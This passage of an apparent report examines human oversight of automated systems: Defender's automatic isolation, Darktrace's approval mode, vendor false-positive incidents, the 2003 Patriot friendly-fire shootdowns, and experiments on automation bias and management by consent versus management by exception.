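The fourth level provides human-in-the-loop control over removing a suspicious file, but attack disruption works the same way at all of the first four levels. Microsoft's configuration guide says that devices at a "semi" level remain subject to it "without the need for manual approval". An administrator therefore cannot use the fourth level to make Defender wait for approval before cutting off a computer. For attack disruption, a group of devices is either subject to automatic action or exempt from it, and the exempt setting also turns off Defender's automatic investigations.

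Administrators can also exclude individual user accounts and network addresses, which is a narrow form of revocation. An analyst who can undo an isolation may not be able to add an exclusion, which requires the security administrator role or higher. If the night-shift operator lacks that role, Defender could isolate the same laptop several times before morning.

Microsoft advises against exclusions, and some evidence supports this. In its annual security report, Microsoft (2025) found that attackers had used exclusions to get past antivirus software in 30% of the human-operated ransomware incidents it observed. Those exclusions were files and folders that the software does not scan, rather than exempt computers. Still, an attacker who learned which computers Defender will not isolate would have a good reason to start there.

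Switching off attack disruption altogether takes longer. In June 2024, an administrator asked other users in *Disable Defender for Identity Automation* (mtcsb, 2024) how to run part of Defender in a detection-only mode, having found no option except to exclude users one by one. According to Microsoft's instructions, customers can now keep alerts without automatic actions, but they have to open a support case and explain the decision. This may be good enough for a company that decides in advance, but it is not much use to one that has 200 wrongly isolated laptops and needs to stop Defender from isolating more.

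### A product that can ask first

Darktrace, a British security company, sells software that lets its owner choose whether actions need human approval, an option Defender lacks. The software learns what is normal for each user and device, and can respond to unusual activity by blocking one connection, blocking all of a device's traffic or quarantining the device. In Human Confirmation mode it recommends an action that an operator has to approve, while in autonomous mode it acts without approval. Darktrace says the owner can also restrict autonomous action to certain times, devices or events, so a company could require approval during office hours and allow automatic action at night, when nobody is there to approve it.

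According to Darktrace, many customers start with confirmation and switch to full autonomy within weeks. AAA Washington, an American motoring club that calls itself "naturally risk-averse" in Darktrace's account, started this way because it wanted to judge the recommendations first. This is a sensible use of the mode, since the operator can reject wrongful actions before they happen. But a few weeks may not be enough. If serious attacks are rare, the operator will mostly see minor cases and learn little about whether the software can be trusted to quarantine an important server.

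Requiring confirmation has a drawback too, because an attack can continue while the software waits for approval. Darktrace describes an attack in which a company's device downloaded a file from an address that no one there had contacted before. The software recommended blocking the connection. The attack continued, the device contacted the address again, and the software recommended a stronger response. Darktrace says that in active mode it would have stopped the download at once. The company chose this example to sell automatic action, and one real attack cannot show how often the same software would have blocked something harmless. But the example does show that software that needs approval cannot stop an attack when no one is reading its recommendations.

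### How little time there is

In February 2025, attackers began encrypting the files of a global shipping company. According to Microsoft's 2025 report, the attack was disrupted 14 minutes after it was first observed, and the encryption stopped 1 minute and 8 seconds after it began. No approval process is likely to work within 68 seconds. But if both periods ended at the same moment, the encryption began almost 13 minutes after the first observation. An alert analyst might have had time to approve an isolation before it began, if the evidence was already strong enough.

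Microsoft describes a slower attack, in which the attackers tried to encrypt a company's devices about half an hour after their activity began. They used a stolen account that Defender had already contained. They tried again later that day with other accounts, and Defender contained those too. Defender protected only the devices that ran its software, and the attackers were working from one that did not.

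The time available to respond is probably shrinking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports the company's finding that AI has cut the time attackers need to find passwords, move between computers and steal data from days to minutes. Microsoft measured all these times itself and sells the remedy, so it has an interest in showing that people are too slow. But even the slower of its two cases would leave little time for an analyst who is asleep when the attack begins.

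### When the software is wrong

In April 2025, a new Microsoft feature for detecting leaked passwords raised false alerts and locked people out of their accounts at many organisations. Field Effect, a security company that sells a similar service, writes that security teams spent hours of a holiday weekend investigating the supposed leak, resetting accounts and answering complaints. Microsoft confirmed only afterwards that the cause was an internal problem with refresh tokens, the digital passes that keep people signed in. The teams could unlock an account quickly, but they first had to find out whether somebody had stolen the password.

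Mechdyne, a technology services company, had the same problem when security software quarantined machines over a file from N-able, a maker of remote-management tools. Other administrators were reporting the same alert online, which suggested a false alarm. But an attacker might have tampered with the file, so Mechdyne kept the machines offline until N-able confirmed that it was genuine. The decision was reasonable, but it made the length of the interruption depend on how quickly N-able answered.

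Some faults take days to resolve. Status notices give the times for two of them:

| Product | What went wrong | Opened (UTC) | Resolved (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WithSecure | False positives after a new release | 28 November 2025, 11:49 | 1 December, 00:37 | 2 days 12 hours |
| Datto AV | Quarantine of legitimate files | 1 April 2026, 16:53 | 3 April, 13:24 | 1 day 20 hours |

The times come from the vendors' notices, as copied in Pingoru's *WithSecure incident* (2025) and Pingoru's *Datto incident* (2026). They run from the first notice to the last, so they leave out any errors before the vendor detected the problem. A customer who restored a file by hand may have had it back much sooner.

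The Datto fault occurred when, in rare cases, a detection module started before the computer had fully applied its policy settings. For a short time, the module could quarantine files that those settings would have allowed. Even a correct exclusion list would not have prevented this, because the module acted before the list took effect. Datto also warned that some of these quarantines might not produce an alert, in which case the supervisor would not have known to undo them until somebody noticed a missing file.

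Defender has made mistakes of this kind too. In May 2026 an update led it to treat two root certificates, which Windows uses to decide which websites and programs to trust, as a severe threat and quarantine them. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that a later update restored them. The reversal was also automatic, which helps when one error affects a very large number of computers.

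### Why acting first is usually cheaper

Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, *A* the extra damage it can be expected to do while the software waits for approval, and *W* the cost of a wrongful isolation until somebody undoes it. Acting first is cheaper on average when

*p × A > (1 − p) × W.*

This resembles the rule for approving gun alerts, where the alternative was to reject the alert. But here the analyst would presumably isolate the computer anyway, so only the damage done during the delay matters.

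Take the accounts clerk's laptop, with invented costs. Isolation costs the company $100 an hour in lost work, and an analyst takes 8 hours to discover and undo a mistake, so *W* is $800. Approval takes 30 minutes on average. In that time a real attack has a 10% chance of spreading to other computers, which would cost $500,000, so *A* is $50,000. With *p* at 99%, the average costs per alert are

*acting first: 0.01 × $800 = $8*

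*waiting for approval: 0.99 × $50,000 = $49,500.*

If the risk of spreading is the same in every minute, waiting for the analyst would be cheaper only if approval came within about a third of a second. Even if it took 45 hours to bring the laptop back online, about as long as Datto's fault lasted, the average cost of acting first would rise only to $45.

Isolating this laptop without waiting for a person would save money on average at any precision above about 1.6%. But at 2%, 49 of every 50 isolations would be mistakes. The clerk's colleagues would complain, administrators would start excluding their computers, and Defender would soon protect very little. Saving $800 is a poor reason for a 99% threshold, but the threshold may persuade companies to leave automatic isolation switched on.

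The calculation also assumes that mistakes happen one at a time. A faulty update can cause hundreds at once, even if precision averages 99%. If all 350 wrongful actions that the monthly figure allows hit one company in a single morning, it would lose $280,000, more than half the cost of the attack it feared. Microsoft's gradual release of new detectors should make this less likely. A limit on how many computers Defender may isolate in an hour without approval would also help, although it could delay the response to real ransomware, which can also reach many computers in an hour.

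### Where undoing comes too late

Even a correct isolation can do harm in a hospital, unlike in the laptop example, where somebody would have had to disconnect the laptop anyway. IlSoftware.it warns that isolating a computer in health care or industry without reliable verification could interrupt old applications or control systems. Limiting automatic isolation to workstations removes some of this risk, but Defender may classify a computer that shows images in an operating room as a workstation.

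Suppose a surgeon is guiding a catheter by live images sent over the hospital's network, and losing them without warning would have a 20% chance of seriously injuring the patient. Isolation carries this risk whether or not the attack is real, so 99% precision does not reduce it. The surgeon needs 10 minutes to reach a safe stopping point. At the rate assumed for the laptop, a real attack has about a 3.5% chance of spreading in that time. Waiting is therefore safer unless a spreading attack would seriously injure about six or more patients.

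In a large hospital it might, so even here waiting is not clearly right. But approval now serves mainly to let the analyst telephone the operating room and give the surgeon time to stop. The analyst hardly needs to check whether the alert is true, since it nearly always is.

Partial isolation could avoid much of the dilemma. IT-Administrator's *Preview* (2026) describes a setting that keeps chosen programs and network destinations available on an isolated device. The hospital could keep only the connection to the imaging system open, though an attacker might be able to use it too. Someone would have to know that the computer needed this connection and set up the exception before the attack.

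It can be difficult to know which computers and accounts to exclude from automatic isolation. Okunytė (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 blocked chlorine warnings at a German theme park hotel, and 15 guests were injured. No security software had isolated anything, but disabling an account that carried such warnings could have had the same result. An administrator going through a list of accounts would easily overlook the swimming pool's, even while remembering to exclude the chief executive's.

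The outage also affected Defender's controls. Jain writes in *Microsoft Outage Hit More Than Outlook* that users had trouble loading pages of the Defender portal, where analysts release isolated devices, and that administrators could have difficulty releasing quarantined emails. Ticong (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* that Microsoft traced the outage to a months-old defect in Windows and to failures in recovery. If Defender had wrongly isolated the operating-room computer that day, the analyst might have known about the mistake but been unable to open the page needed to undo it.

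Microsoft provides a script that forces an unresponsive device out of isolation. Each script works for only one device and expires after three days, presumably to limit how much an attacker could do with a stolen copy. A hospital therefore cannot download one for every important computer and keep them in case the portal goes down.

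## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

An analyst can reconnect a computer that Defender isolated by mistake, but a missile crew cannot undo a hit. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Patriot crews could stop the system from firing and could abort a missile in flight, but these powers did not prevent either shootdown.

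### From a radar track to a launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a control station in a shelter on the back of a truck. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the control station is the only part with people in it during an air battle. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two screens, and a third soldier handles communications. Up to six batteries report to a battalion headquarters, where a similar crew coordinates them.

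The radar searches the sky and tracks whatever it detects. The computer classifies each track from its flight path and other characteristics. The battery also sends a coded radio signal, called IFF (identification friend or foe), and a friendly aircraft with working equipment replies automatically. The computer then labels the track, for example as a friend, unknown or hostile, and ranks the targets by priority. After a launch, the radar guides the missile for most of its flight.

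In semi-automatic mode, the crew is in the loop because it has to select a target and order the launch. In automatic mode, the crew is on the loop because the computer selects targets and fires unless the crew stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that an engineer told him the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles, so the Army's early guidance told crews not to use automatic mode.

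In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had to defend against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that came too fast for a crew to control each step of an engagement. The Army considered the results a success and came to rely on automatic mode. But the mode was mostly all or nothing and gave the crew few chances to influence what the computer did.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the official inquiry, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so the battery seemed to be the target. There was no reply to the identification friend or foe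 (IFF) signal. The crew fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. An aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado probably failed to reply because its IFF equipment had lost power, a fault that might not produce a warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the equipment before take-off, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any signal during the mission. Nobody had loaded the Patriot system with the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. With those codes, the system might have been able to identify the Tornado, unless the power failure had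 disabled both modes.

The crew also knew little about what else was in the air. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The inquiry considered that more information about the surrounding air traffic would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

Sources differ on how long the crew had to decide whether to engage. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may have different starting points, such as the track's first appearance and its classification as a missile. The crew might have had time in a minute to ask the nearby battery whether any aircraft were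 returning to the base, but in under 10 seconds they could do little more than read the symbol and accept or reject it.

The crew's best option was to wait. The inquiry found that the software would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed to risk their own lives, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

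The British summary does not name the mode in use, but it says that the crew launched the missile and had time to decide, which suggests that they ordered the shot. Hawley instead traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. He describes the batteries in the later shootdown as in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so crews may have been able to set the mode separately for each kind of threat. If the crew in the earlier shootdown did order the launch, human-in-the-loop control failed too, because the people who approved the launch had learned to trust the classification.

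### The F-16 that fired on a radar

Soon afterwards, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile system. According to Fox News, a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

These accounts omit how the software had classified the F-16 and which mode the battery was using. The mode probably made little difference, because the harm came from tracking the aircraft rather than launching a missile. A pilot who detects radar tracking may expect a missile within seconds, so tracking an aircraft can be more dangerous than turning a camera, though the two may seem equally harmless.

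The pilot needed to know that the radar was friendly, and the crew needed to know that the pilot felt threatened. If the crew had recognised the F-16 early enough, they might have changed how the radar tracked it or warned the pilot through headquarters. But they could not ignore friendly aircraft, because a radar has to track them to tell them from enemy ones.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, according to Hawley, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference.

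The tactical director, who coordinated the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning from a bombing mission. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

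The commanders had in effect revoked the system's authority to fire by putting the launchers on standby. Any order to prepare the launchers would therefore restore that authority, even if the person who gave it did not intend that. A separate switch for permission to fire would have prevented this. A message on the director's screen that a ready launcher would fire at the reported missile immediately might also have prevented it.

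Other accounts describe the error differently. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports an official finding that two batteries mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile. CBS-11 News (2004) found evidence that friendly aircraft appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles, and Hawley's own 2007 report says the system misclassified the F/A-18.

A better IFF system might have saved White if the software misread his aircraft. If the track was false, no aircraft was at that position to reply, and the lack of a reply would have seemed to confirm a missile. Hawley's later account seems more likely because it explains in detail how a shot at a false target could hit a real aircraft. Two batteries reporting the same missile might also have seemed to confirm each other, even if the same interference had misled both.

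It is also unclear how much blame the people involved deserve. According to NBC News, the investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its public summary gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it thought there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

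A fair judgement depends on how long the missile was in the air. The Daily Universe's *Casualty of War* reports that White radioed that he was being tracked and had only about four seconds to evade the missile. The tactical director may have had longer, but first had to realise that an order to get ready had caused a launch. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished.

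### Two wrong engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion, two of which were friendly aircraft. This 18% error rate prompted the Army to ask Hawley's laboratory for an assessment. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was even lower.

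Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The risk to a pilot on a single sortie was low, though UPI (2003) reports that avoiding Patriots was one of White's main concerns in his last email home. An operator about to fire wants to know how likely the target is to be hostile. That probability was 9 in 11, or 82%, a far higher positive predictive value than that of the gun detectors in earlier sections, but low for an irreversible action.

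The Defense Science Board gives the ratio of friendly sorties to engaged ballistic missiles as 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, a missing IFF reply is weak evidence of an enemy. If IFF failed on 1% of sorties and no enemy missile ever replied, there would be 410 silent friendly aircraft and 9 silent missiles, so about 98% of silent tracks would be friendly.

The classification criteria have to distinguish missiles from silent friendly aircraft. If one silent friendly aircraft in 200 flew like a missile, about two would meet the criteria, along with the nine real missiles. Criteria that let through a tenth as many friendly aircraft would reduce the two to 0.2, and only about 2% of the tracks that met them would be friendly. This example leaves out false tracks, but it shows why the British inquiry wanted narrower criteria. They would help only if they still covered every missile that Iraq might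 fire.

The case for accepting some errors is strong. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. As far as the crews knew, some of the missiles could have carried chemical warheads.

The rule from the previous section gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The two wrong engagements killed three people, or one for every three real missiles. Suppose requiring a person's approval would have prevented both. Acting first would still have saved lives overall if waiting for approval would have led to more than one extra death for every three real missiles. That seems quite possible for missiles aimed at bases full of soldiers. The assumption also probably overstates the benefit of approval, since the Patriot crew that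 shot down the Tornado probably approved the shot.

The Army could have lowered this error rate by loading the Mode 1 codes, narrowing the criteria or separating "ready" from "fire", none of which would have added a second to the response to a real ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but this campaign involved nine missiles in 30 days.

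### Trained to trust the system

In 1992 Hawley wrote a working paper on the risks of automated air defence that warned of this kind of accident. The Army Research Laboratory published it after the shootdowns as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). A member of the Army's investigating team later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

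His first explanation is that the crews trusted the system without checking it. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not include this information. They learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The British inquiry found much the same thing, and added that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Experiments on complacency, covered in the next section, suggest that such trust is common among people who supervise reliable machines.

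The second is training in drills instead of judgement. An Army board criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". A crew could pass by carrying out each step in the right order without understanding the air battle as a whole. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and had cut training after 1991, because it believed automation reduced the need for expertise.

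Solving this would take better training as well as more of it. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites estimates that expertise in a complex activity takes 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice. The practice should include difficult cases and prompt feedback from an expert who can explain why a decision was right or wrong. Crews also need to understand, at least roughly, how the software reaches its conclusions so that they can tell when to doubt them.

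Operators will rarely get such practice from real engagements. With 11 engagements among up to 40 American batteries, the average battery had about one chance in four of engaging anything during the invasion. Each battery also needed more than one crew to cover the day, so an operator could go through the whole war without once deciding whether to fire. Simulators can fill some of this gap, but Hawley warns that they do not always prepare people for the extreme situations where their judgement matters most.

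This leads to his third explanation, that it is hard to stay ready to intervene in a system that rarely needs it. Major General Michael Vane, who requested the assessment, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." During that minute, an operator has to work out what the system is doing before deciding whether to stop it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the crew has full power to override it.

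Hawley's argument has limits. Much of the public evidence about Patriot crews comes from him and his colleagues, because the full official reports are classified. He also admits that his field can predict what kinds of errors people will make much better than when or how often they will make them, so a warning that crews will eventually trust a wrong classification is hard to disprove.

Training could not have fixed everything. The Defense Science Board lists poor IFF as the first shortfall and poor information sharing as the second, ahead of Patriot's automatic protocol. A better-trained crew might have waited before firing at the Tornado, but would still have lacked a picture of the surrounding air traffic. Training would probably have helped more with the F/A-18, because a tactical director who understood automatic mode would have known what "ready" meant.

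### What changed afterwards

The quickest change was to the rules. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that campaign, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. Hawley points out that approval often takes too long against ballistic missiles, and that luckily there were no more of them to stop.

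The British inquiry recommended more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, also recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with a controller after each take-off. By May 2004, the Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations. The check seems especially useful because it would find a fault that appeared after the ground test, while the crew could still turn back or follow the procedures for aircraft without IFF.

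The Army developed new software, called Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the problems from Iraq. It also tried moving firing decisions from the two people in the battery's control station to a larger team at battalion headquarters, which would have more information. The Army needed to test, among other things, whether this team could decide fast enough.

In a 2006 test of the software and the new team, simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley's 2007 report. He attributes part of this to the participating soldiers' poor preparation, so the test is weak evidence against the software itself, though it is stronger evidence that new software did not make up for poor training.

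Instructors also added incidents like those of 2003 to training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported that by 2017 training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. This suggests that crews had learned to handle situations like those of 2003 but had not become much better at handling unfamiliar ones.

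The screens took even longer to change. Defense News reported around 2018 that Patriot's manufacturer was working on the first redesign of its displays in decades. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* describes a later plan to connect Patriot and other missile defences to one command system. That could give an isolated battery the wider picture that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked, if the connection works when needed.

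### Supervised air defence now

According to Defense.info, current American rules let crews respond rapidly to ballistic missiles but set different rules for aircraft and cruise missiles, which move more slowly. This is sensible because it reserves the slower process for targets that allow more time and are more likely to be friendly. It still depends on correct classification, however. The computer labelled the Tornado as a missile, so a rule that protects aircraft might not have protected it.

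In June 2025, Patriot crews defended Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against an Iranian missile attack. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in a briefing quoted by The War Zone that, in preparation, the crew outside turned a key that gave control of the missiles to a lieutenant inside the control vehicle, who could expect about two minutes to respond. A physical key makes the transfer of authority hard to miss, unlike the order to ready the launchers in 2003.

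California Insider's *How 44 US Soldiers Defended a Key Base From Iranian Missile Attack* gives estimates of 14 to 19 missiles. A Qatari officer said only one hit the base. Caine said the defenders had "only seconds" for complex decisions. If 14 missiles arrived within two minutes, a lieutenant who considered them one at a time would have less than 9 seconds for each. In such an attack, a person can hardly review each shot, but can realistically supervise the defence as a whole, for instance by stopping all launches if a friendly aircraft appears.

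Missing a real threat can be just as deadly as shooting down a friendly aircraft. *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (MPR News, 2026), an Associated Press report, covers an Army investigation into an attack early in the 2026 war with Iran. A veto would not have helped in that attack, and stricter criteria for classifying something as a threat could make such misses more common.

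In the same war, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters on 2 March. All six crew members survived, according to US Central Command's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Some early reports suggested that a Patriot might have been responsible, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible.

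If so, a pilot made much the same mistake that people feared an automatic system would make. Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion* relays accounts of a sky full of missiles, drones and friendly aircraft, and of heightened tension after the deadly drone attack. Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have saved the F-15Es, because a person had probably already made the decision to fire.

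## Experiments on whether supervisors catch the machine's errors

One of Hawley's explanations for the Patriot shootdowns was that crews trusted the system without checking it. Experiments can test this kind of explanation because the experimenter decides when the machine fails and can count how often people notice. People miss many of these failures, even after being warned that the machine is imperfect, and they seem to miss more when they have other work to do.

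### Missing the failures of a steady machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed at a constant high or low level for some participants and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

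After about 20 minutes, people supervising an automated routine that performed at a constant level were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in performance. The constant group included people whose routine was always poor, so its consistency may have mattered more than its quality.

The effect disappeared when participants only had to monitor the system. They then caught failures efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability changed. Few control room operators have only that task. An operator who also answers the radio, lets in deliveries and writes reports is more like the participants who also had to steer an aircraft. Testing how well someone watches a screen in a quiet room will therefore probably overstate their performance on shift.

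### When an aid helps and when it misleads

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for this design. Eighty students followed a moving circle with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. A gauge that entered its danger zone stayed there for 10 seconds, the same length as the lockdown countdown in the invented control room.

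The aid gave no prompt for 6 of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another 6. Missing an event because the aid did not report it is an omission error, and following a wrong instruction is a commission error. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

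| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 94% | 82% |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 59% | 97% |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 35% | Nearly all |

The percentages are calculated from Skitka's averages, and the last entry from the difference between the totals. In the second row, any response counted, even an incorrect one, so those figures make both groups look slightly better than they were.

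Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one. Too much trust in the aid does not easily explain this, because the students guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Perhaps they followed it because that took less effort than reading the gauges while steering, although students with the aid did not rate the experiment as any easier.

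Even so, the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. They got about 11 more routine events right than the group without it, but about 6 fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. If each of those 12 had counted twice as much as a routine event, the students without the aid would have scored higher. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the results as a warning about modern cockpits. That reading is fair if the rare failures are the dangerous ones, as they probably are in a system that can lock down a school.

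Across 18 other experiments that compared different amounts of automation, more automation generally improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed and people had to take over. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation between the amount of automation and performance was about 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after a failure. Some experiments showed no such loss. The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the control room, that is the step from labelling an object as a rifle to deciding to lock the doors.

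### Students and professionals

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that experts as well as novices are prone to complacency and automation bias, and that simple practice does not cure complacency. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a 2010 review for the US Army by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, cites a 2001 study in which Mumaw and colleagues found that pilots noticed only 1 of 32 unexpected changes in the mode of an automated aid.

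Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that wrong software recommendations made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms. Their task is fairly similar to a gun-detection reviewer's, since both involve looking at an image that software has already assessed.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. After a false lockdown, a reviewer may likewise be sincere but wrong in recalling a trigger on a clarinet, so an investigator should save the picture and the screen as the reviewer saw them.

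The error rates are harder to generalize from the laboratory. The aid failed Skitka's students in about one event in eight, which should have reminded them to check. Someone supervising a more reliable system would get fewer reminders and might do worse. Professionals might do better, because they have more training and much more to lose from a mistake. Findings are mixed even for the familiar task of supervising a car. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but others did not. The experiments are good evidence that a supervisor can miss obvious errors, but a site that wants to know how often its own supervisors miss them will have to measure it.

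### Consent compared with exception

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control with management by consent, where the machine waits for approval, and management by exception, where it acts unless overruled. Their participants controlled one, two or four simulated aircraft that attacked targets. The automation's advice was either always right or right 95% of the time.

As Chen and colleagues describe the results, people working under consent destroyed the most targets per missile fired, and their aircraft took the least damage. They also had the best situation awareness, or knowledge of what was happening, followed by people under manual control and then those under exception. Adding aircraft reduced awareness under all three arrangements, most of all under manual control.

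When the advice was only 95% reliable, people working under consent double-checked it and reported a higher workload than under exception. The lighter workload under exception may therefore have come partly from checking less, which would make it a poor reason to prefer exception, at least where the checks matter.

In a 2004 follow-up, Ruff and colleagues gave participants two or four aircraft, with automation that suggested new routes and identified targets. Participants hardly used the automation and, unlike in the first experiment, did not perform significantly better under consent than under exception. Time pressure raised perceived workload under exception but not under consent, the opposite of what the experimenters had expected. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) cites both experiments as evidence for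 consent, but Chen and colleagues' more detailed account supports this only for the first.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, obtained a result that favours management by exception. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft in two half-hour sessions, one of which had many more changes of plan. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. In the busier session, those using management by exception scored significantly higher than those using the level most like management by consent, but not significantly higher than those with less automation.

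The level most like consent also had an unusual display, which predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. Operators tried to perfect the schedule for all four aircraft instead of dealing with the next few minutes, and they fell behind. The poor result may therefore be due more to the display than to asking for approval.

Sometimes a target came off the list during a session, and participants then had to avoid attacking it. A red message in a chat window and a sound announced the change. Participants still attacked eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier session. This resembles the principal's mistake at Kenwood High School, where the cancellation of a gun alert also arrived as a separate message.

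These eight wrong attacks are too few to show that the exception level caused any of them. The difference between the levels was not statistically significant, and people with manual control also made more of these errors than people at the two middle levels. Mitchell and colleagues still report in their summary that there were more wrong attacks at the exception level, and Chen and colleagues repeat this and treat it as a sign of complacency.

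In a 2001 simulation that Chen and colleagues describe, Olson and Sarter found that pilots under time pressure often did not detect conflicts before they agreed to the automation's plan, especially when the automation did more than they expected. A reviewer who approves a gun alert might make a similar mistake, thinking that approval only notifies the school when it also locks the doors and calls the police. The approval button should list every action it triggers.

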